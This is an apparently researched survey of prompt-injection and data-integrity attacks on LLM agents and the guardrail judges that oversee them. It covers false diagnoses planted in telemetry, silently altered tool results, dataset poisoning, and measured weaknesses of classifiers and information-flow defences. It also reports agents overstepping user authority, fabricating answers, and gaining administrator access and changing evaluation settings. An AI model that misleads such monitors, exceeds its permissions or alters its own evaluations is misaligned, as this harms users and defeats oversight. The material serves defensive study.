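Summaries were the easiest target. They seldom described an attack as harmless and more often omitted it or played it down, so a monitor searching for the label "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. A guardrail judge that reads another model's summary instead of the log itself would have no sign of an attack the summary omitted.

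Averaged over all four kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed outputs. That average makes the defences look more effective than they were, because half of its figures come from texts that rarely worked even with no defence. For the two effective kinds, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%, and the keyword filter did just as well, at about 23%.

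Fixed outputs also seem to have made one result worse. Marking the fields as data cut the success rate of false authority claims on labels to 15%, but the rate was 33% when the researchers added fixed outputs. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction takes effect too late, after the model has read the claim, and that a narrower choice makes "benign" verdicts more likely, but they did not test this. Each rate is uncertain by 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% could be due to chance, but the rise to 33% is less likely to be.

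The study tested one small, older model on artificial logs, so its figures may not hold for newer models. The researchers also built a simple simulation from the results of earlier prompt-injection studies. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time on undefended labels, but the actual rate was zero.

### False diagnoses in IT operations

A wrong label can delay the response to an attack, but some systems also act on what they read. For example, companies use agents to find and repair faults in their software. These agents rely on telemetry, meaning the logs, performance measurements and request records that running software produces. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could steer such an agent through its telemetry. As in the security-log study, the attacker could use only the public interface, and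 the pipeline itself was not compromised.

The text that reached the telemetry gave a plausible but wrong cause for a fault and recommended a repair that would weaken the system. The researchers used three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the harmful repair in 90% of the 180 trials.

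The attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against the older GPT-4o. Another model decided whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 decisions they checked by hand.

Ordinary injected commands did far worse than the false diagnoses. The researchers tried ten standard commands in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. In just over half of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. The false diagnoses consistently got past three detectors built to catch prompt injection. The GPT-4o fact-checkers described earlier also resisted commands better than false evidence. The false diagnoses work by giving the agent a reason to act, though they also include a recommendation, so they aren't purely false evidence.

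The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to its explanation. A person or judge asked to approve the repair would see a correct, private detail beside a false cause, and checking that detail would only make them more confident in the diagnosis.

Pasquini and colleagues then built a defence that uses the regular structure of telemetry. Before the agent is deployed, the defence sends a unique marker through every public entry point it can find and searches the telemetry for that marker. An outsider can write anywhere the marker appears. The defence then creates a template for each affected type of telemetry entry to separate the outsider's text from the parts the software produces.

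Once the agent is running, the defence replaces each piece of outside text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still link 50 errors to one user. Human operators keep access to the original telemetry.

When the researchers repeated the attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded, and the agents didn't get noticeably worse at their normal work. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the defence removed every hostile text before the agent could read it. The test does show that the templates covered all the entry points the attack used. An entry point missed during set-up would remain open, and so would telemetry without a regular structure. The defence also can't stop an attacker who plants a malicious tool among those the agent uses.

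The approach depends on outside text being of little use to the agent. That is reasonable for repairing servers, since what a visitor typed as a username rarely causes a fault. The approach works poorly for security logs, because an attempt to break into a database often appears in the requested address, and replacing the address with a label would hide the attack along with the hostile text.

For security logs, Manivannan and Alharthi propose partly separating the provider's own fields from the client's text. The system would use only the provider's fields, such as the identity behind a request, to decide which events belong together. It would shorten the client's text and mark it as data. Their prototype groups events this way but does not implement the other protections. Even with those protections, the model would still read the client's text, and many attacks still worked in Pandey and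 Bhujang's tests when fields were marked as data.

### A tool that silently returns wrong results

Anyone who can alter data inside the pipeline is more powerful than the attackers in these two studies. Listing the fields that outsiders can write to won't help, because the false value may be in a field that only the company's own software fills in. A bug in a unit conversion or an outdated description of a database column has the same effect without any attacker.

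In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) built ToxicBench to test this second kind of failure. It runs the same agent on the same task twice. In one run, the agent receives the tool's correct result. In the other, the tool still works properly, but a program between the tool and the agent changes the result. The false result contains no instructions. The source table stays correct, so the agent can always find the right answer by going back to it.

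One task asks which store had the highest revenue. In the table, it is Store B, with $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A" with the same amount. Because the amount is correct, a range check would not catch the error.

The main test had 118 tasks and ran a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools:

| Framework | Right answers, correct tool | Right answers, altered results | Adopted the false result unchecked | Recovered |
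|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% | 32% |

The last two columns count only runs in which a false result reached the agent (74% to 86% of runs). "Adopted unchecked" means the agent gave the false answer without noticing a problem or looking for more evidence. "Recovered" means the agent noticed a problem or looked for more evidence, then answered correctly. In some of the remaining runs, the agent answered correctly without showing any sign of checking.

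Tao and Yin also compared kinds of error on a smaller set of tasks, averaging over three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B) in the three frameworks. They counted an agent as having checked a false result if it then used a tool again and obtained relevant evidence.

| What was false | Adopted unchecked | Checked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a total, average or rate | 62% | 21% | 22% |
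| Label on a result | 55% | 21% | 21% |
| Which group received a treatment | 50% | 18% | 18% |
| Order of a ranking | 37% | 17% | 17% |
| Description of the data (outdated) | 33% | 67% | 65% |
| Retrieved evidence (misleading) | 22% | 44% | 35% |
| Meaning of two columns (swapped) | 0% | 46% | 46% |

The last two columns are nearly equal in most rows, which suggests agents that checked usually recovered. The first row has slightly more recoveries than checks because an agent could also notice a problem without using a tool again. Most agents didn't check numbers and labels, perhaps because a plain figure gives no hint that anything is missing.

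Claude was the most resistant. Its average success rate on numerical tasks fell from 99% to 78%, compared with a fall from 99% to 49% for GPT and from 86% to 53% for Qwen.

The tables had at most 12 rows, and the researchers introduced all the errors deliberately, so these rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. An audit found that 204 of 3,319 recorded changes might not have altered the intended value. Leaving out the affected runs raised the rate of unchecked adoption in the main test by only one to three percentage points.

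*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found the same weakness in a wider range of models and tools. It tested 14 models with web search, a code runner and a second language model as tools. On average, agents adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. False results often replaced correct answers that the agents had given without tools. In their written reasoning, some agents questioned a result and even stated the right answer. When prompted to verify results, agents adopted fewer false ones from all three tools and largely kept their accuracy when the tools were correct.

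### What a successful call shows

ToxicBench was designed to present every false result as the output of a successful call. A success message usually means that the request had the right form, the program ran, and something came back in the expected format, all of which can happen when the returned value is false.

Bayes' rule shows how much a success message is worth:

odds that the result is true, after the message = odds before × P(success | true result) / P(success | false result)

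If false results report success as reliably as true ones, the fraction is 1 and the message doesn't change the probability that the result is true. An attacker who alters results will try to keep the fraction at 1 by leaving the message unchanged. The message gives some information when faults are accidental. Suppose 5% of calls go wrong and half of these produce an error message. About 2.6% of the calls that report success are still wrong, because the message rules out only the faults that the software can detect.

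The same holds for calls that change data. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied airline customer-service agents. Some of their tools carry out any correctly formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures observed, the database was left in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. A guardrail judge that relied on the tools' messages would have found nothing wrong in those sessions.

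In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents tended to admit that they had no answer when a tool refused a request outright, but invented one in up to 38% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data. The kind of fault affected how often agents invented answers more than the choice of model did. This is a reason to design tools that return an error when data is incomplete, instead of returning partial data.

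A verification tool can mislead in a similar way if it checks less than its name suggests. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the locations of the events made the evidence physically impossible, but the available tool compared only times. Gemini 3 Flash called the tool, received approval and correctly reported that the timestamps were "in full alignment", but none of the eleven models in that case challenged the locations.

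### Checks that read the same data

Agents may fail because they don't check, so Tao and Yin tried making Claude Haiku 4.5 check. A single run gave the right answer on 89% of tasks with altered results. Running the agent twice and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%. When the second run received the first answer and instructions to verify it, the rate was 90%, and a longer checklist raised it to 97%.

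These figures are weak evidence that a simple retry works better than deliberate verification, because the automatic scoring missed several correct answers from the verification runs. When people scored 20 tasks, both methods reached 100%.

The retry worked because only the first suitable result in this test was false, so the second run could read correct data. That may not be the case elsewhere. A further experiment isolated this effect using 24 tasks on public data. When agents received fresh, correct evidence, those that started again were right in 48 of 48 attempts, and those that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48. When the evidence was still fully corrupted, both groups were right in 0 of 48.

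Tao and Yin also ran the three two-run methods with a tool that could keep returning false results. When the tool altered every matching result, no agent adopted a false answer without checking it, but agents still adopted one after checking in 3% to 38% of affected runs, depending on the method and kind of task. Tao and Yin counted 101 such cases across all the repeated-error tests. In 78 of them, the agent had checked, as a cautious agent should, but every relevant check returned corrupted evidence.

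A fixed rule requiring every judge to "verify before approving" would therefore help only if the second check used a different source. None of the 133 tasks in the original set had one, since every check went back to the same files. The refund judge has the same problem if it queries the tracking service twice. A second query could catch a momentary fault, but not a program that changes the date every time. A photograph of the delivery, stored by another system, would be a better check.

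### What pipeline monitoring compares

The judge can't detect whether data changed on the way, but the operator can monitor the pipeline from outside. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three comparisons for doing this in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. Their example is a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their past success rates. An attacker falsely reports failures for a secure library and successes for a malicious one, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious one.

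The operator can first compare the number of reports sent with the number received. If the clients sent 10,000 reports and the analysis system received 9,400, something has lost or removed 600 of them. If it received 10,300, something has added at least 300. Counting will not reveal a report whose contents changed on the way, because the totals still match. To detect such changes, the operator has to compare the contents, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data does.

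This comparison also misses false reports that a client sent deliberately, because the pipeline carries them unchanged. The second comparison can help by measuring how much of the total comes from one source. If a single customer account produces 90% of a tool's failure reports, the problem may be the account rather than the tool. A high share isn't proof, because large customers naturally send more reports, so the operator needs to know what share is normal. An attacker with many accounts could also keep each one's share low.

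The third comparison is between the current settings and the approved ones. An attacker can leave the events untouched and change the rule that interprets them, for instance by redefining an error code as a success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July 2026. The agents also changed evaluation settings, according to a company account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026). A log of settings changes is useful only if the systems it monitors can't edit it.

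Zhang, Wang and their co-authors argue a position and report no tests of these comparisons, so it is unclear how many attacks the comparisons would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

The agent's own software can also alter data, as Shah and Kathrotia (2026) show in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. When an agent's context grows too long, the software replaces older messages with a summary. In one set of tests they cite, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If the refund agent's summary drops "only to the original card", a judge that reads the summary will apply its policy to an incomplete request. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording the input and output of every such step. Hashes can verify steps that should leave the data unchanged. A summary is supposed to differ from its source, so checking it takes another model, which hostile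 text in the source could also mislead.

Copies also need to be compared with originals in AI training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten public datasets that list web addresses, mostly for images, with a label or caption for each. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years after the list was made. By then, some addresses have lapsed, and anyone who buys one could supply different images. For $60, the researchers could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this kind.

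They recommended publishing a hash of each image along with its address, and six of the ten datasets adopted such checks. These checks also reject images that someone has only resized or cropped, so users lose some good data.

The same paper describes a second weakness. Some datasets include periodic copies of Wikipedia. If a malicious edit is online when the copy is made, it stays in the copy even after editors remove it from the site. Hashes would not fix this, because everyone who downloads the copy gets the same text with the correct hash. Carlini and colleagues suggested making the time of copying unpredictable, or delaying a copy's release so that editors' corrections could go into it.

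## Judges that are not shown untrusted content

Comparing copies with originals can't expose a false statement that an outsider wrote and the pipeline delivered unchanged. Some operators avoid this problem by not showing the judge any outside text. Google does this in Chrome, and Anthropic does it in its coding agent, Claude Code. Both judges decide whether to approve an action based mainly on the user's request and the agent's proposed action.

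### Buying a T-shirt in Chrome

Chrome's Gemini-based agent can browse and shop for the user. A planning model reads web pages and chooses each action, so text on a page can mislead it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the planner chooses. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. Parker doesn't list what the metadata includes.

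Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt. The planner reads a shop's page and proposes adding a shirt to the cart. The critic compares this action with the user's goal and approves it, so Chrome adds the shirt.

Suppose a hostile customer review on the same page leads the planner to open the user's email instead. The critic isn't shown the review, but it vetoes the action because opening the email doesn't help to buy a T-shirt. The planner receives feedback and tries again, and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

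Chrome uses other checks alongside the critic. Another component, which also reads no web content, decides which websites are relevant to the task. The agent is also supposed to pause and ask the user before it completes a purchase. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, confirms that the critic still reads only metadata. Neither article gives an error rate for the critic.

### A shell command in Claude Code

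In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. It also removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

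In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent reads a file containing instructions to send the project's passwords and keys to an outside address. Reading a file needs no approval. A separate program scans the contents before the agent sees them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

If the agent still proposes to send the keys, the command goes to the classifier, whose first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before it decides. The classifier hasn't seen the file, but it blocks the command because the user never asked for the keys to be sent anywhere. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

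### What the launch figures establish

Anthropic published three sets of results when it introduced the classifier:

| Test | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data-theft attempts missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for instance by deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. The second stage cut the number of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from about 850 to 40, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions.

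The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions, or 17%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

The interval doesn't account for other weaknesses in the sample. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage, which can make the results look better than they would on new cases. The data theft test is larger, so its interval is narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%, but its attacks were generated and may not resemble real ones.

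In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't authorize overwriting the shared history. The classifier could read the user's words but misjudged what they authorized, so hiding tool results from it doesn't seem to have been the main cause.

### Newer figures

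In August 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier's 11% miss rate doesn't show that it had improved on the original 17%, because the new commands were "clearly dangerous", whereas most of the earlier misses that Anthropic examined involved unclear consent.

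The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

A third test provides little evidence on whether to hide tool results from a judge, because the models it compared differed greatly even without one. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which hides tool results from its judge, but 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, whose reviewer reads them. With no approval checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so auto mode had almost no attacks left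 to stop.

Independent results are less favourable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 128 deliberately vague tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The tasks involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting files or code branches. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Codex's checker approved 78 of 84 such actions, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

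These rates are high partly because the checkers lacked the rules they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as a limit on whose files the agent could delete. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%. Small samples were again a problem. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions three times without the added rules and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

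### The missing job number

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to cancel a job on a shared computer, and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123. The classifier isn't shown the results of the agent's queries, so it can't check whether the agent got that ID from a real query or made it up. It also can't check who owns the job. Anthropic acknowledges the first problem and accepts it in exchange for protection against injected text.

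Yang and colleagues measured how much this kind of missing information matters. They had nine models judge the same recorded actions with and without tool outputs:

| What the judges received | All out-of-scope actions missed | Out-of-scope job cancellations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 58% | 55% |
| Request with the rules added | 9% | 60% |
| Request with the rules and tool outputs | 2% | 4% |

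Stating the rules was enough for most actions. It didn't help with job cancellations, because the command contained only a number and the owner's name was in an earlier tool output. Adding tool outputs to the original requests without the rules didn't help overall either (the miss rate was 62%), so the judges needed both the rule and the fact it applied to.

None of the tool outputs in this experiment contained injected text, so the drop from 60% to 4% reflects the benefit of reading them but not the risk. In real use, attackers who can write to those outputs could undo some of that gain.

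An operator can also have the judge block anything it can't verify. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes such a rule for commands that delete whole folders. If a command refers to a folder through a variable whose value the classifier can't see, the classifier blocks it. The agent can then resubmit the command with the folder's full path, which identifies what will be deleted. Resubmitting the job cancellation wouldn't help, because the full job number still doesn't show who owns the job.

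### Contamination through the agent

Parker claims that web content can't poison the Chrome critic "directly". The content can still affect the critic indirectly, because the planner reads the page and the critic judges what the planner proposes.

The remaining protection depends on whether the misled action still fits the user's request. The critic can reject a visit to the user's email during a shopping task. But if the user wants the best-reviewed T-shirt and fake reviews lead the planner to choose a poor one, the critic can't distinguish adding that shirt to the cart from adding a good one. Hiding the page from the critic therefore works better against instructions that change the task than against false evidence about how to do it.

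An agent can also copy outside text into an action, for example when it writes a message or a file. Delegation creates another route, because Claude Code can pass part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent, which receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's message. A classifier that saw only the subagent's session could mistake a task the user never requested for an authorized one. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the first agent hands it over and review the subagent's work when it finishes.

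According to the current documentation, however, the classifier's input includes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that teams often keep with a project's code. The file is only as trustworthy as the people who can change it. Anthropic makes the classifier ignore auto-mode settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own exceptions. The documentation describes these inputs for checks that Claude Code requests itself, but in many newer sessions Anthropic's servers carry out the review instead.

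Both kinds of judge can fail. Anthropic's classifier has missed harmful actions, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers misled the Codex reviewer into approving commands.

### How much of the transcript to supply

Anthropic's classifier did worse on the overreach test when Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tool results back into its input. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. This is plausible, since harmless added documents also changed the verdicts of other guardrail judges.

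Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, and the test set had only 52 actions. Anthropic also describes adding the agent's messages and the tool results together, so either or both could have caused the drop. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *ScopeJudge*. They collected 100 sessions in which agents ran security tests with limits on what they could touch. The tasks tempted the agents to break those limits. Five professional security testers read the full sessions and labelled all 4,897 tool calls, 7.7% of them as violations by majority vote. Eight models then judged every call with five different amounts of context.

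The table shows the results for GLM-5.2, the most accurate judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the judge reads | What outsiders could influence | Violations caught, GLM-5.2 | Share of GLM-5.2's blocks that were correct | Cost per 1,000 calls, GLM-5.2 | Violations caught, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General policy and proposed call | The proposed call | 0% | 0% | $0.79 | 0.5% |
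| User's request | Nothing more | 79% | 40% | $1.38 | 81% |
| Earlier tool calls | Text the agent copied into those calls | 87% | 50% | $3.22 | 43% |
| Summaries of tool results | The summaries | 86% | 51% | $4.81 | 40% |
| Full results and the agent's reasoning | Both of these | 86% | 53% | $6.01 | 44% |

Showing the judges the user's request made by far the biggest difference, because the request contained the limits. Without it, the judges had only general rules and let almost everything through.

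Showing the judges earlier tool calls helped GLM-5.2 but nearly halved the share of violations that Sonnet 4.6 caught. Sonnet 4.6 blocked about 6% of all calls instead of 15%, although a larger share of its blocks were correct. Anthropic's auto mode classifier used Sonnet 4.6 at launch and received roughly the same kind of input, but its instructions and tasks were different, so 43% is not an estimate of auto mode's accuracy.

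For both models, adding the tool results changed little. Across the eight judges, giving the judge the full transcript instead of the earlier calls changed the F1 score by 0.02 or less in most cases, often at nearly twice the cost. The exceptions were Nemotron 3 Ultra, which gained 0.09, and GPT-5.4-mini, which lost 0.05.

Withholding tool results therefore reduced most judges' accuracy only slightly on these tasks, unlike in the job cancellations that Yang and colleagues studied. This is probably because the request stated the limits and the call usually showed the target. A cancellation that identifies a job by number is harder to judge because the relevant fact appears only in the tool result.

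GLM-5.2, the best judge, stopped about 330 of the roughly 380 violations when shown the request and earlier calls, but it also blocked about as many legitimate calls. Its best F1 score was 0.66, compared with an average of 0.78 when each human expert was scored against the other four. Caldwell and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

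The researchers measured accuracy and cost but not exposure to attack. The second column of the table shows where hostile text could enter, but no attacker tried those routes. The researchers therefore treat the results for longer transcripts as an upper limit on how much the extra context can safely help, since an attacker could only make those results worse. Even without an attacker, the extra context in the last two rows helped GLM-5.2 very little compared with the request and earlier calls alone.

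### Facts collected by trusted software

Trusted software can collect facts for a judge separately, so that the judge gets more information without reading the agent's tool results. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier, so the agent cannot misreport it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the effects of a command. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its behaviour depends on a file whose contents don't appear in the command. A judge that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

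The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records what it does. The judge receives a short report listing changed files, attempted network connections, and any reads of passwords or keys. Caper keeps the result if the judge approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool with hidden harmful behaviour. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper cut the share of harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both setups used the same agent and the same judge model.

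A further comparison separated the effect of more conversation from the effect of better evidence:

| What the judge reads | Tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and report of its effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Full dialogue and report of its effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The full dialogue made the judge more cautious without helping it distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. The report did help it distinguish them, and worked best here without the dialogue. These tasks suit such a report because all the hidden harm consisted of deleting or overwriting files. In other cases, the judge would need the user's request to decide whether a deletion was wanted.

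The report also contains some outside text, since it includes file names and short extracts of changed files. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who planted text there or wrote a tool that behaved differently in a sandbox. The method also depends on being able to undo the action, which isn't possible for a message that has already reached another company's server.

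### Which judging tasks can work this way

Withholding untrusted content works best when the user's request and the proposed action are enough to decide the case. For example, sending private keys to an unknown address is wrong whatever a file says about it. *PlanGuard* (2026) extends the approach with a planner that reads only the user's instruction and lists the actions the task should need. A second component then compares each proposed action with the list. This suits tasks that the user can describe in advance, but it would be harder to use for repairing a fault, where the right step depends on what the agent finds.

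The approach doesn't suit judges that must assess the untrusted content itself, such as fact-checkers, advertisement reviewers and models that sort security alerts. An operator can still remove material these judges don't need, but the text most likely to mislead them is often the text they have to examine.

The refund judge falls between these cases. It can compare the proposed refund with the customer's request without reading the help page or the comments on the parcel's tracking page, but it needs the courier's delivery date. The shop could pass on only the date, in a fixed format. That would leave no room for instructions, but the date could still be wrong.

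## Tracking where data came from

Passing the judge only a specific value, such as a delivery date, keeps instructions out, but the judge still has no record of who supplied it. Several systems record the origin of each piece of data and use it to decide what an agent may do.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) develops an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output and refers to it only by a name, like a variable in a program.

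Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program before any model has read the email. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
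2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter gives the address the same label, because it came from the email.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted addresses. If it doesn't know the address, it can ask the user for approval.

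A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step, because the program already exists. It could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, which is the weakness in Willison's original design that the labels counter. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record both where a value came from and who may read it, so a policy can also keep a private document from going to an outsider. CaMeL's interpreter applies fixed rules, so persuasive text has no effect on it, whereas Chrome's critic, which CaMeL partly inspired, relies on a language model for its verdict.

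Willison quotes two limitations from the CaMeL paper: users must specify and maintain these rules, and people who see too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that some features of the restricted Python used for CaMeL's programs make it hard to analyse, before a program runs, how data will flow through it.

The CaMeL paper describes the system as effectively solving AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. But the protection can also keep agents from completing much of their ordinary work. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of ordinary tasks. Each run took 26.6 seconds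 on average, about six times as long as with the researchers' own system.

The developers of a competing system ran that test, and much of the loss may come from the newer benchmark, AgentDyn. They cite an earlier result in which CaMeL completed 0% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. If CaMeL also scored 0% with the three AgentDyn agents in their own test, it must have completed about 54% of tasks with the four AgentDojo agents (31.0 × 7 / 4). A program written in advance works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds, as when a user asks it to work through a to-do list.

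### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a hidden variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Trusted results stay visible. The planning model can pass a hidden variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also read the text itself, but everything it does from then on counts as untrusted. A policy check, which is ordinary software, then blocks consequential actions such as payments.

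A label can be more detailed than "trusted" or "untrusted". It can list everyone who might have written the data, and the lists add up when the agent combines two sources:

writers(x and y together) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ana and Ben can edit one file and Ben and Cara can edit another, a summary of both may contain text from any of the three. But the list of permitted readers shrinks, because only someone who is allowed to read both files should see the summary.

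Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts come from one set of tests, and the percentages of completed tasks come from runs without attacks:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
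| FIDES without policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy stopped the attacks with or without hidden variables, but the variables helped the agent complete more tasks under it. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the policy and 42% with it, while FIDES completed 50% with it. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead under the policy grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. But a stronger model can't recover every lost task, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocks payments once the agent has read an untrusted file.

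The zeros depend on two choices by the researchers. They didn't count attacks that changed only the text of a reply. They also labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack targets, which required knowing in advance where hostile text could appear. An operator has to work out where it could appear, and one field wrongly labelled as trusted could let an attack through.

FIDES can also restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, although these tests didn't use that feature. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, so a policy might let the agent act on it. But when a judge is deciding on a refund, a single false yes can determine the outcome.

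### Agent-Sentry

CaMeL and FIDES use fixed rules for the final decision. Agent-Sentry gives a guardrail judge information about where the data came from, but only in cases that simpler checks can't settle.

For each argument of a tool call, such as a recipient or an amount, the system records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. A classifier looks at this pattern without reading the retrieved text, and allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, the system looks up sensitive values in a list from earlier legitimate runs. If that doesn't settle the matter, the judge receives five things:

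- the user's request
- the proposed call
- the origin of each argument
- a few earlier tool calls
- a short excerpt from each untrusted source that supplied an argument

Tags mark the excerpts as data, and the judge is instructed to treat any command or claim of authority inside them as a sign of attack.

Sequeira and colleagues show why tracking origins can help, using the example of an email address that is legitimate in some tasks and the attacker's target in others. A list of approved addresses must either include it and let the attack through, or exclude it and block legitimate tasks. In the attack, Agent-Sentry records that the address came from an untrusted source, and the judge blocks the message because the user never asked to email anyone.

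The results depend on which runs the researchers used to set up the system:

| Test | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own benchmark, learned classifier, new runs | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, rules built from the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, rules tested on new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, rules built only from the researchers' own benchmark | 95.0% | 79.1% |

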